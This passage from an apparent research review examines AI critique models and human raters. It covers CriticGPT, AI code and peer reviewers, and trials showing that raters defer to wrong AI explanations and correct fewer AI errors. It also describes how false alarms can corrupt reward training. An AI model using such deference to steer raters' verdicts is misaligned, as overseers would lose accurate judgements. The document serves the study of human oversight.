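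Wen and colleagues found a positive result on exams with an answer key, in the study where graduates answered questions and then judged other people's answers. On all five exams, people who read two answers and two judgements of them beat a majority vote of five independent answers, though by only 1.6 points on one exam and 8.8 on another. The more relevant part used exams on which the AI did better than the people. The AI answered each question, judged pairs of its own answers, and then judged pairs of those judgements. A person read the AI's output up to one of these levels and gave their own answer. In ten of the twelve comparisons (two exams, two sizes of model and three levels), people were more accurate than the AI output they had just read. On mathematics with the larger model, for example, people who had read two of the AI's answers scored 69%, against 63% for the AI.

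This shows that people can sometimes correct an AI that is better than they are at the task, but the set-up makes it easier for them to beat the AI's score. That score is the average over the two outputs that the person saw. When the two disagree, a person who picks at random will match it on average, so any skill at telling good from bad shows up as a gain. Wen and colleagues had also removed every question that the AI always or never got right, which left the questions on which its answers vary and a reader's choice matters most. The margins were also small, between 1.6 and 8.6 points.

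Other kinds of AI help can make verdicts worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked AI answers using an AI-written explanation decided quickly but relied on it too much and became less accurate.

Direct trials of AI critiques with human raters were still small in 2026. In one feasibility study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, working separately, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish anything, and the right score is unknown. But if a shared critique does bring raters' scores closer together, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right, because they may all be agreeing with the critique. The study raises this concern and leaves open how to write critiques that support people without anchoring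 them.

### Naming the right flaw

A rater can reject a bad answer for the wrong reason, and the verdict alone won't reveal that. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five sets of worked solutions in which experts have marked the flaws, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Some flaws are natural, such as GPT-4's mistakes on medical exam questions, and others are planted. For one set of graduate-level science questions, experts, most of them with PhDs, reworked deliberately wrong solutions so that a non-expert would believe them even after searching the internet.

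The collection tests critics without a rater. The critic has to say whether a solution is flawed and, if it is, name the error. Another AI model then decides whether the critic's description matches the experts'. When Recchia and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at noticing that a solution was flawed but worse at saying why. Only the explanation of the flaw gives a rater something to check.

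On the medical questions, the best model named the error in 80% of the flawed solutions, while an individual clinician did so in 34%. A rater with medical training would probably miss most of these errors without help, so a critic could help a great deal, but the rater would rarely be able to supply what the critic left out. The models did much worse at spotting faulty reasoning in arguments that reach the right verdict about a program. The best model identified the faulty reasoning 40% of the time, and programmers 26%. A critique can fail in the same way, by correctly rejecting a broken program but blaming the wrong line.

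The experts who built the answer key often disagreed with each other. Recchia and colleagues had at least two reviewers read every sentence of the AI's arguments about surgery. Both objected to 598 sentences and only one objected to another 479, so they disagreed about 44% of the sentences that either had flagged. The researchers also set aside 97 of 319 medical exam questions because neither clinician had chosen the official answer. When two specialists with half an hour per question can't agree on whether a flaw is real, a rater's decision to keep or delete a critic's comment isn't a reliable test of whether the flaw is real either.

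### What critics find that people don't

One argument for assistance is that people and models notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human reviewers' comments on 179 proposed code changes with ChatGPT's review of the same changes. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human comments and raised many issues that the people had not, about 40% of which were meaningful. The two lists together contain more real issues than either one alone, along with many unimportant comments. But this gain depends on reviewers still listing issues themselves, which assisted raters tend to do less.

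Scientific peer review shows something similar. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged the individual points in human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. They accepted 92.3% of the top-rated human reviewer's points as correct, and the rates for the three AI reviewers were 6 to 10 percentage points lower. But the AI reviewers raised more significant issues. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey conducted after the AAAI-26 conference added AI reviews. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, but 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. These opinions about the reviews can't reveal a flaw that neither the human nor the AI reviewer mentioned.

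Planting errors in papers makes it possible to measure what share of them a critique system catches. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems caught 57–73% of the subtlest errors planted in real papers, while two open-weight models tuned for reviewing caught almost nothing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the systems may also have raised a great many of them.

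The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. In the summary experiment, by contrast, missing content was the main thing the critic helped people notice. The difference may be that a critic of a summary can compare it with the original passage, while a reviewer of a paper has to know what ought to be there.

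## False alarms and what they cost

Litvak's experiment lacks a count of false alarms, which matters because a critic can catch more planted errors simply by reporting more problems. Suppose a critic has five possible comments on a program, with chances of being right of 90%, 70%, 40%, 20% and 10%. If it makes only the first three, the rater will get 2.0 real flaws and 1.0 false alarm on average. If it makes all five, the rater will get 2.3 real flaws and 2.7 false alarms. The last two comments sometimes catch a real flaw, but they are usually wrong because the critic has the least reason to make them. A stronger critic is more likely to be right on every comment, but its last comments are still the least reliable.

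McAleese and colleagues saw this pattern throughout the CriticGPT project. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the bug, and the models that invented bugs most often were also the most likely to catch real ones. On both planted and natural bugs, model critiques contained invented problems and nitpicks (correct complaints too small to matter) far more often than human critiques. CriticGPT's critiques contained them substantially less often than ChatGPT's, and contractors who worked with CriticGPT had a rate between those of CriticGPT alone and people alone. The researchers still describe the absolute rate as "quite high".

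The comparison is a little unfair to the models because it counts critiques with at least one false alarm or nitpick, so longer critiques do worse even if each comment is equally reliable. If one comment in five is a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 20% for a critique with one comment and 59% for a critique with four.

One of the paper's sample critiques shows why false alarms are hard to filter out. It concerns Python code that encrypts and decrypts text. The encryption step produces a tag, a short value that shows whether anyone has altered the encrypted text, but the code discards it. CriticGPT points this out, and a rater can confirm it by reading two lines. Another comment objects that the code imports its library, pycryptodome, as Crypto instead of the "preferred" Cryptodome, and so risks a clash with an older, insecure library.

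McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on this code describes an invented bug, but they don't say which. The import comment is more likely to be the invented one, because pycryptodome installs itself as Crypto and the other name belongs to a sister package. But the old and new libraries can clash if both are installed, so the comment is partly true. To reject it, a rater has to know how Python packages get their names, and the comment is worded as confidently as the one about the tag.

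### Choosing how many comments to make

McAleese and colleagues wanted to control the length of critiques without retraining the critic each time. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, uses the critic's reward model and works in rounds:

1. The search forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage from the answer, and the critic completes the critique in four different ways.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the search keeps the best two.
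3. The search removes any closing remarks from those two, forces the critic to quote another passage, and collects four continuations of each. That makes eight new critiques.
4. Two more rounds of scoring and extending bring the total to 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28.

The forced quotation makes the critic comment on something at points where it would otherwise have stopped. From all 28 critiques, including the short ones from the first round, the search then picks the one with the highest value of

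reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

Suppose critique A scores 2.0 and highlights two passages, while critique B scores 1.4 and highlights five. With a modifier of 0.1, A gets 2.2 and B gets 1.9, so the search picks A. With a modifier of 0.3, A gets 2.6 and B gets 2.9, so it picks B. The choice flips at 0.2 because B scores 0.6 lower and has three more highlights, a difference of 0.2 per extra highlight. The modifier is in effect how much score the researchers will give up for one more highlight.

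The four settings tested gave critiques with about two, three, four and five highlights on average. Longer critiques were more comprehensive but contained more invented problems and nitpicks. The main results use the setting with four highlights.

Without the search, CriticGPT was so cautious that its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. The search also improved ChatGPT's critiques, but never made them highly precise. Contractors working with CriticGPT did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting, because their critiques were comprehensive and had fewer spurious comments.

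McAleese and colleagues did not know which point on the curve is best for training a model. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of critic-assisted ratings for each setting and train on each set, which they considered too expensive. The curve can't answer this question because both axes are rates at which one critique beat another. It shows that one setting is more accurate than another, but not what share of its comments are false.

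### What a finding is worth

In 2025, Trębacz and colleagues gave a formula for the value of showing a finding to a developer:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug wastes 60 minutes if nobody catches it, any comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes on average. A comment with a 10% chance loses 8 minutes on average (6 − 5 − 9 = −8). The break-even chance is the checking time plus the false-alarm time, divided by the time a caught bug saves plus the false-alarm time, or 15/70, about 21%.

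A comment can be worth checking even if it has nearly a four in five chance of being wrong. But this threshold applies to each comment, not to the critic's average. The five comments at the start of this section are right 46% of the time on average, yet the last two, at 20% and 10%, both lose time. The threshold also varies greatly with the kind of finding.

| Finding | Minutes saved if right | Minutes to check | Minutes lost to a false alarm | Break-even chance of being right |
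| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 5 | 10 | 21% |
| Ordinary bug that is hard to confirm | 60 | 60 | 10 | 100% |
| Severe bug that is hard to confirm | 600 | 60 | 10 | 11% |
| Point of style | 3 | 5 | 10 | never worth showing |

The last row is why Trębacz and colleagues say that a technically correct comment can have negative value. Their example is pointing out a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. The second row resembles the case where Trębacz spent an hour finding out that a comment was right. By this calculation, the reviewer should not have made that comment unless the bug was serious.

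The formula treats each finding separately, but false alarms also affect later findings. Developers who see too many stop reading the comments, so they miss even correct findings about severe bugs. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted modestly lower recall to keep developers' trust.

### Code review in practice

Users can instruct OpenAI's reviewer, part of its Codex coding agent, to report only the most certain and critical problems, as many problems as possible, or anything in between. These instructions trade precision against recall, while more context can improve both. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

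This makes sense if many false alarms come from missing information. A reviewer that sees only a function with no check for empty input can't know that every caller checks first. Extra computation helps in a similar way. In OpenAI's tests, a small computing budget was enough to find a large share of the known severe issues, and a bigger one mostly reduced false alarms.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. OpenAI reports that 52.7% of its comments lead developers to change their code (the share is somewhat lower when Codex wrote it), and that over 80% of reactions to the comments are positive. Neither percentage measures precision. A developer may ignore a correct comment for lack of time or change the code because of a false one, and the second figure includes only people who chose to react. Trębacz and colleagues hired very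 experienced engineers to judge the comments, and found that it is hard to tell whether a comment is right about code you don't maintain.

An independent study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 open-source Python projects. Project members marked 54.8% of the Codex comments as resolved, against 67.2% for Cursor, an AI code editor, and 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot. The Codex figure is close to OpenAI's own 52.7%, but the two are only loosely comparable because marking a thread as resolved doesn't always mean changing the code.

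These rates do not rank the reviewers by precision, because they also depend on the kind of comments each one makes. Of the resolved comments, 89% of Codex's were about functional defects, while many of Copilot's were about documentation or other ways to write the same code. The strongest predictor that developers would resolve a comment was a code suggestion they could apply directly on GitHub, so a reviewer could raise its rate by making easy suggestions.

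Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions under unresolved comments where the developer had replied. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but not closed the thread. In 67, the developer said the comment was wrong, and in 112, that the code was deliberate. More than nine in ten unresolved comments got no reply, so nobody knows why developers left them unresolved.

The 112 deliberate cases matter most for critics that assist raters. In one, the AI reviewer flagged an alert as slow to disappear, and the developer replied that this was the desired behaviour. Although the comment described the code accurately, it got the purpose wrong. The developer could easily dismiss it, but a contractor rating code written for a stranger can infer the purpose only from the stranger's request, and might well mark the answer down.

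OpenAI now lets projects write such knowledge down as rules for the reviewer. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) reports that in the company's main test, the reviewer found 98% of the required problems with the rules and 58.3% without them. These problems were violations of the projects' own rules, so a reviewer without the rules was bound to miss many. Broad rules easily created noise, and narrow ones that also described a safe alternative worked better. The team also tested whether the reviewer avoided commenting on clean changes, but Srikanth gives no figure for that.

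The lowest false-alarm figure comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several AI agents search for bugs in parallel, then check the candidates to filter out false ones. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, even though the system finds an average of 7.5 issues in changes of over 1,000 lines. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's proposed changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.

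A separate checking step probably removes many false alarms, but the 1% counts only the wrong findings that engineers marked. If they marked only one in ten, the real rate could be close to 10%.

### Why training can tolerate more false alarms

OpenAI tolerates more false alarms in the automated checks that reward its coding model during training. How many it tolerates depends on who has to deal with them.

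Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, 10 of them flawed, and a check flags 9 of the flawed ones and 27 of the 90 sound ones. Three in four of these 36 alarms are false, and a developer who received them would soon stop looking. In training, though, nobody reads the alarms. A sound solution passes 70% of the time and a flawed one 10%, so over many attempts the model still earns far more by writing sound code, although the false alarms make the reward noisier and slow the learning down.

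This works only if the false alarms fall more or less at random on sound solutions. If the check always objects to one harmless style, the model learns to avoid that style. When a critic assists raters, its false alarms take up the time of the person who has to read every comment, and they can also affect the model trained on the resulting verdict.

### Reviews of scientific papers

Specialists have measured AI false alarms most carefully in reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours marking whether each of 2,960 criticisms of 82 Nature-family papers was correct, significant and well evidenced.

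| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were right less often than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, even though they could raise only five points per paper and should have been able to pick their safest ones. Human reviews had no limit and averaged 8.8 points. But the comparison favours the humans, because the scientists chose the top-rated reviewer after reading all the reviews. Two scientists who judged the same criticism also disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.2 was wrong.

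The last column reverses the order of the top two. GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human, but its points were more often worth making. In the value formula, a larger saving can make up for a lower chance of being right. The other two models' advantage over the top-rated human on this measure was within the noise.

Of the scientists' 260 remarks about weaknesses, 54 concerned AI reviewers that didn't know what a field treats as normal, and 46 concerned demands that were too harsh or out of scope. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing the details that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. An expert answered that CERN keeps such material internal and doesn't expect authors to release it. Comments like this are accurate but give the problem too much weight.

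Another 37 remarks concerned false alarms, in which the AI reviewer wrote that something was missing although the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper devoted an equation and several lines to that correction. Raters can catch such errors by searching the paper, but only if they doubt the comment enough to look.

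The same researchers built a benchmark in which an AI judge replaces the scientists, and one result there is an exception to the rule that longer lists are less precise. When GPT-5.4 was limited to five points per paper, it raised 27% of the best human points, and 94% of its own points met all three standards. With a limit of fifteen, it wrote about seven points per paper, raised 42% of the best human points and was still 95% precise, so the lower limit had excluded sound comments. The exception doesn't extend to long lists in general, since two other review tools that wrote 11 and 19 points per paper were only 60% and 58% precise.

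A larger trial gave similar results, though the evidence is weaker. At AAAI-26, all 22,977 papers in the full review received an AI review, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports 5,834 survey responses. On a five-step scale, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but 0.38 points worse for overemphasising minor issues and 0.22 points worse for making technical errors. Some complained that the length of the AI reviews made extra work. Respondents chose whether to answer, and the survey recorded their opinions of the reviews' accuracy without checking it.

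The AAAI system already checked its own draft for unsupported claims. Writing the final review can also lose real findings. When the researchers planted errors in how papers presented their significance, the stage devoted to such errors caught 53% of them, but the finished review included only 45%.

### When the rater believes a false alarm

A rater who rejects a false alarm loses a few minutes. If the rater accepts it, it can enter the training data as a verdict against a sound answer.

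Suppose a rater compares two answers to the encryption question. Answer A checks the tag and imports the library as Crypto. Answer B discards the tag and imports the library as Cryptodome. The critic raises its mistaken objection to A's import and misses B's lack of a tag check. A rater who trusts the critic picks B, and the reward model learns to score insecure code above secure code. Without the critic, the rater might still have missed the flaw in B, but would have had no reason to mark A down for its import.

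Suppose raters working alone choose the better answer in 70 of 100 comparisons, and a critique model's false alarms persuade them to reverse 7 of those 70 correct verdicts. The model's real findings must then correct at least 7 of the 30 wrong verdicts to keep the ratings as accurate as before. If they correct none, the split falls from 70–30 to 63–37. In the usual reward-model formula, the better answer's lead shrinks from 0.85 points to 0.53, so training favours it less strongly.

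Raters let some false alarms through in both the CriticGPT study and the summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues, but neither study measured how often a false alarm changed a verdict. In the AAAI survey, 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. The survey doesn't show how many of those changes were improvements.

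The closest test is the choice between a working and a failing program, where the critic's comments gave no significant gain. False alarms may have cancelled out the benefit of good comments, but the researchers suspect that the critic couldn't spot the bugs.

Nitpicks can distort a rating even when they are accurate. In the summary experiment, raters gave lower marks when they had help, and most of the extra flaws they listed were minor. If raters take off a little for every listed flaw, a long and thorough answer may lose more marks than a short one, because it gives the critic more to comment on.

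Like other rating mistakes, these errors harm training most when they follow a pattern. If the critic flags the same harmless import line in every answer that contains it, and raters keep believing the criticism, answers without that line will score higher for no good reason.

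## How raters' verdicts change when the AI help is wrong

False alarms do little harm if raters reject them, so it matters how often raters overrule the AI when it is wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this. Suppose an AI judges 80 of 100 answers correctly, while raters judge 75 correctly alone and 80 with the AI's help. The raters may have weighed the help sensibly, or they may have added nothing by agreeing with the AI every time.

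To tell these apart, researchers split the items by whether the AI is right:

human accuracy = P(AI right) × P(human right, given AI right) + P(AI wrong) × P(human right, given AI wrong)

The last factor is the correction rate, the share of the AI's errors that raters correct. Copying the AI hurts accuracy only when the AI is wrong, because its error then stands. If the AI's help lowers the correction rate but raises accuracy on the items the AI gets right, overall accuracy can stay the same. Raters are over-relying on the AI when they do worse with its help than without it on the items it gets wrong.

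A high correction rate alone is weak evidence of good judgment. On yes-or-no questions, a rater who always contradicted the AI would correct all of its errors but get every other question wrong, and a rater who tossed a coin would correct about half of the errors.

### Fewer corrections behind a steady total

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, with 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters. The 3,957 questions came from eight datasets, and many resemble the work of overseeing an AI, such as deciding whether an assistant's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Three raters answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the panel's.

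Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order, and raters weren't told which one the model favoured. A third group worked with Gemini 3 Flash, which broke the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Raters then edited its entries and completed the rest. The study tests whether people who see an AI's view of a question adopt its mistakes, though neither kind of help is strictly a critique.

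The table converts the published percentages into numbers per 1,000 questions.

| Questions | Number | Raters alone get right | Raters with help get right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| All, with Sonnet's candidate answers | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |
| Gemini wrong | 366 | 132 | 80 |
| Gemini right | 634 | 493 | 565 |
| All, with Gemini's pre-filled parts | 1,000 | 625 | 645 |

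With Sonnet's candidate answers, overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but the correction rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6% while accuracy on the questions Sonnet got right rose by 7.3 points. With Gemini's help, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would adopt the method, even though the correction rate fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

The 127 questions in the first row are the ones people could add to Sonnet's correct answers. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unassisted panel would score 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. With the panel that saw Sonnet's candidate answers, that maximum drops to about 72.4%.

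Shi and colleagues also tried to recover the loss afterwards by using the human answer only where the rater was more confident than the model. On questions the model got wrong, combining its answers with those of raters who had seen candidate answers was still 7.2 points less accurate than combining them with those of unassisted raters. Raters with pre-filled parts reported higher confidence, so the rule used their answers more often, and their combined result was half a point below the unassisted one, a difference within the noise.

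These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people to conditions at random. On the household robot questions, 11 people supplied all the unassisted answers, compared with 21 people who saw candidate answers and 43 who saw pre-filled parts. On one dataset, an over-strict rule for reading answers silently dropped a quarter of the unassisted answers and almost none from the pre-filled condition. This accounted for most of the apparent gain from help until the team fixed the rule. Still, the correction rate was around 15 points lower with each kind of help, which is a large drop to attribute to differences in who signed up.

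A question counts as "AI wrong" here if the model's own separate answer was wrong, but the help on screen could differ from that answer. On a set of 300 factual questions, the benchmarked models could search the web but the assistants couldn't. Panels that saw Sonnet's candidate answers scored 26.3 points lower on that set than panels working alone. Many of those losses were probably on questions that Sonnet had answered correctly with search, so the correction rate leaves them out. Its fall from 36.7% to 20.6% may therefore understate how readily people followed bad help.

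The averages also obscure gains. Both kinds of help improved accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when the law or medicine calls for treating groups differently. On detailed plans for a household robot, assisted raters became more willing to approve, so their accuracy rose on safe plans but fell on unsafe ones, from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with pre-filled parts.

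Raters followed the model's preferred answer even though they weren't told which one it was. On questions where Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, few of the people who picked from the list chose the right candidate: 11% on questions about deception, and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. The order was random and the ranking was hidden, so the short rationales are the most likely explanation. A model probably writes a better case for the answer it ranks highest.

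In one example, the AI help was similar to a critic's. A user had asked about the bad effects of music on hormones, and raters chose between two replies that made the same four points. One reply ended with a question about whether these points resembled what the user had seen in a movie. The user had preferred that reply, and all three unassisted raters chose it. The parts pre-filled by Gemini included a statement that the user's message did not mention a movie, and they marked the reference as "hallucinated or irrelevant". Sonnet's rationale also included an objection to it. All six assisted raters chose the other reply.

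The movie had probably come up earlier in the conversation, in a part the interface did not show. If so, the objection was a false alarm, and it was persuasive because it was accurate about everything on the screen. The example is ambiguous, since the unassisted raters reported only middling confidence and the missing context makes the correct choice harder to determine. But raters of real conversations will often have less context than the user had, and so will the critique model.

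### Evidence without a verdict

Raters' verdicts depend heavily on what the assistant shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) varied this systematically at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether a single sentence from a Gemini answer was accurate. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned to check facts, so it came from the same family as the answering model. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict.

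The researchers ran the assistant up to 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. Across 1,918 sentences, its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people did better, so a developer would want human verdicts there. Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 raters each, rated these uncertain sentences. One group worked without the assistant, and the others saw different parts of its output.

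| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Accuracy overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | roughly 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two numbers in its row. A figure caption gives the overall accuracy of unassisted raters as 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3%, and only 67.3% is consistent with the breakdown by whether the AI was right.

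The full explanation with verdicts improved raters' verdicts most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and the overall gain was not significant. Adding the confidence score did not prevent the harm, and neither did warnings in the tutorial and on the screen that the assistant made mistakes. Raters who saw a verdict and a confidence score without reasoning also over-relied on them. When raters saw only the verdict, the harm was not significant.

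Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, which was within the noise. Search results without the selected quotations made no difference, so the assistant's selection of passages was useful. An AI can collect good evidence and then draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who sees only the evidence isn't exposed to that conclusion. Jain and colleagues point out that they sorted cases only by whether the AI's final verdict was right. Some of the evidence in the "wrong" cases may have been sound, which would make it easier for raters to do well there.

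The benefit also appeared in a complete system, in which the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and panels of raters judged the rest. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 91.3% when the panels had quoted evidence, 89.3% when they had no help, and 87.7% for the AI alone. The raters with quoted evidence may have had more practice, because the researchers had opened that run to everyone who had taken part before.

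In a variant of the experiment, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Without AI help, these raters were 67.1% accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong, compared with 61.4% for unaided raters who weren't offered the bonus. But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than those who worked alone, so they weren't deferring to the AI just to save effort.

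The gain from evidence did not last either. When the researchers repeated the comparison with the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience of checking facts, unassisted accuracy on the uncertain sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the fullest output, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, were 70.0% accurate. This was the only one of the three kinds of help in that round that was significantly worse than no help.

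This matters for critique models because contractors who rate answers for a living are more like the practised raters than the newcomers. An assistant that helps in a one-week trial may be useless or harmful to the same people after six months, unless it improves too. The experiment can't separate practice from other changes, such as weaker raters dropping out, but either would leave a developer with a different workforce from the one in the trial.

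### Arguments for both answers

Another remedy is to show raters reasoning for both sides. One of the ten groups of raters in the DeepMind study saw two complete outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. These raters scored 64.9%, not statistically different from the 67.3% of those working alone, and this held both where the AI's usual verdict was right and where it was wrong. The second output removed both the harm and the benefit of a single one. The raters may have ignored both outputs, since they had twice as much text to read as in any other condition. The model also had not been trained to argue for a side.

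Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found something more encouraging. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The participants knew little about these subjects and got 55% right at first. They then discussed each question with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI chatbot, after learning that it was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-3.5 answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Before the discussion, half of the participants read two arguments written by GPT-4, one for each answer.

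After the discussion, participants got 71% right, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. Those who had read both arguments were not significantly more accurate overall (73% against 69%), but they moved less far towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. The researchers had not planned the comparison on those questions, so it is weaker evidence than their main tests. People who had read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers overall, because the model was usually right and reading a case against it made them trust it too little.

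The model was wrong on one question for each of the 192 participants, and only 72 of them (37.5%) corrected it, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the chatbot had argued for the right answer this time, so the participant only had to agree. In 40, the participant got the chatbot to contradict itself or combined information from several questions to reach the answer. The other 12 corrections came from misclicks, outside help, prior knowledge or apparent luck. Questioning a model until it contradicts itself takes skill, but it doesn't work on a model that is consistently wrong.

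The two experiments with opposed arguments are hard to compare. DeepMind's raters could look things up, and they saw only sentences on which the AI had low confidence. Participants in the other study had no outside sources and would otherwise have heard mainly the chatbot's side, so the opposing argument gave them a reason to doubt it. Opposed arguments may help most when raters would otherwise defer to the AI, but that is also when they are least able to tell which argument is better.

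In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who consulted a chatbot did better than both the chatbot and people working alone, a seemingly promising result for human oversight. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions people did worse when they talked with the model for more than one turn. This fits a simple strategy of answering the questions you know and accepting the model's answer on the rest, which requires no skill at spotting a bad argument. The strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, so its advantage shrinks as models learn more.

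### A model that guides the check of its own answer

The second study by Recchia and colleagues comes closest to the question of lineage, because the model being evaluated also helped evaluate itself. They hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions in the same fields over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read a long answer from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching it online, with generative AI tools forbidden. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

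Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Such a list is not strictly a critique either. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The list gave high priority to looking up the two words that differed between the options, and low priority to checking whether the sentence had a better translation altogether.

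The lists did not help. Freelancers who had them answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those without them. The final probability they gave the correct answer averaged about 76% with lists and 79% without. Neither difference was significant. The two groups were also equally accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, which were the ones the lists were meant to help with.

Another planned analysis found that the group with lists improved slightly less between their first and last estimates. The reason seems to be that they moved less far towards GPT-4's answers when it was right, perhaps because the lists made them more doubtful. Both groups moved equally far towards its wrong answers.

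The study ran in two waves, and the lists lowered scores only in the first, to 72% from 74% without them. In the second wave, the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and dropped the instruction to keep verifying claims after reaching a conclusion. Scores were 75% with the lists and 74% without them, a difference within the noise. That wave had only 39 people, so a small effect would have been hard to detect.

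The quality of the advice may explain part of this. Legal, medical and Lojban experts judged that about 40% of the suggested questions, and half of the high-priority ones, were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. For each of GPT-4's wrong answers, at least one suggestion looked useful. But the freelancer had no way to know which one, and could spend the 20 minutes confirming correct parts of the answer.

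In both groups, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong, and the bonus for correct answers did not prevent this. The researchers call this confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who checks those one by one will find support each time. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing an AI answer and scored 73%, the same as the others. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 freelancers in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer lowered the others' scores, but it clearly didn't raise them.

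### Four readers of one critique

In all of these experiments the AI offered an answer, or material for reaching one. Only the small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* gave people a written critique. Its four readers gave a conference paper three 5s and a 6, while the original reviewers' scores had been much further apart. The conference's scale has no score between 5 (just below the acceptance threshold) and 6 (just above it), so the readers were as close together as they could be without all agreeing.

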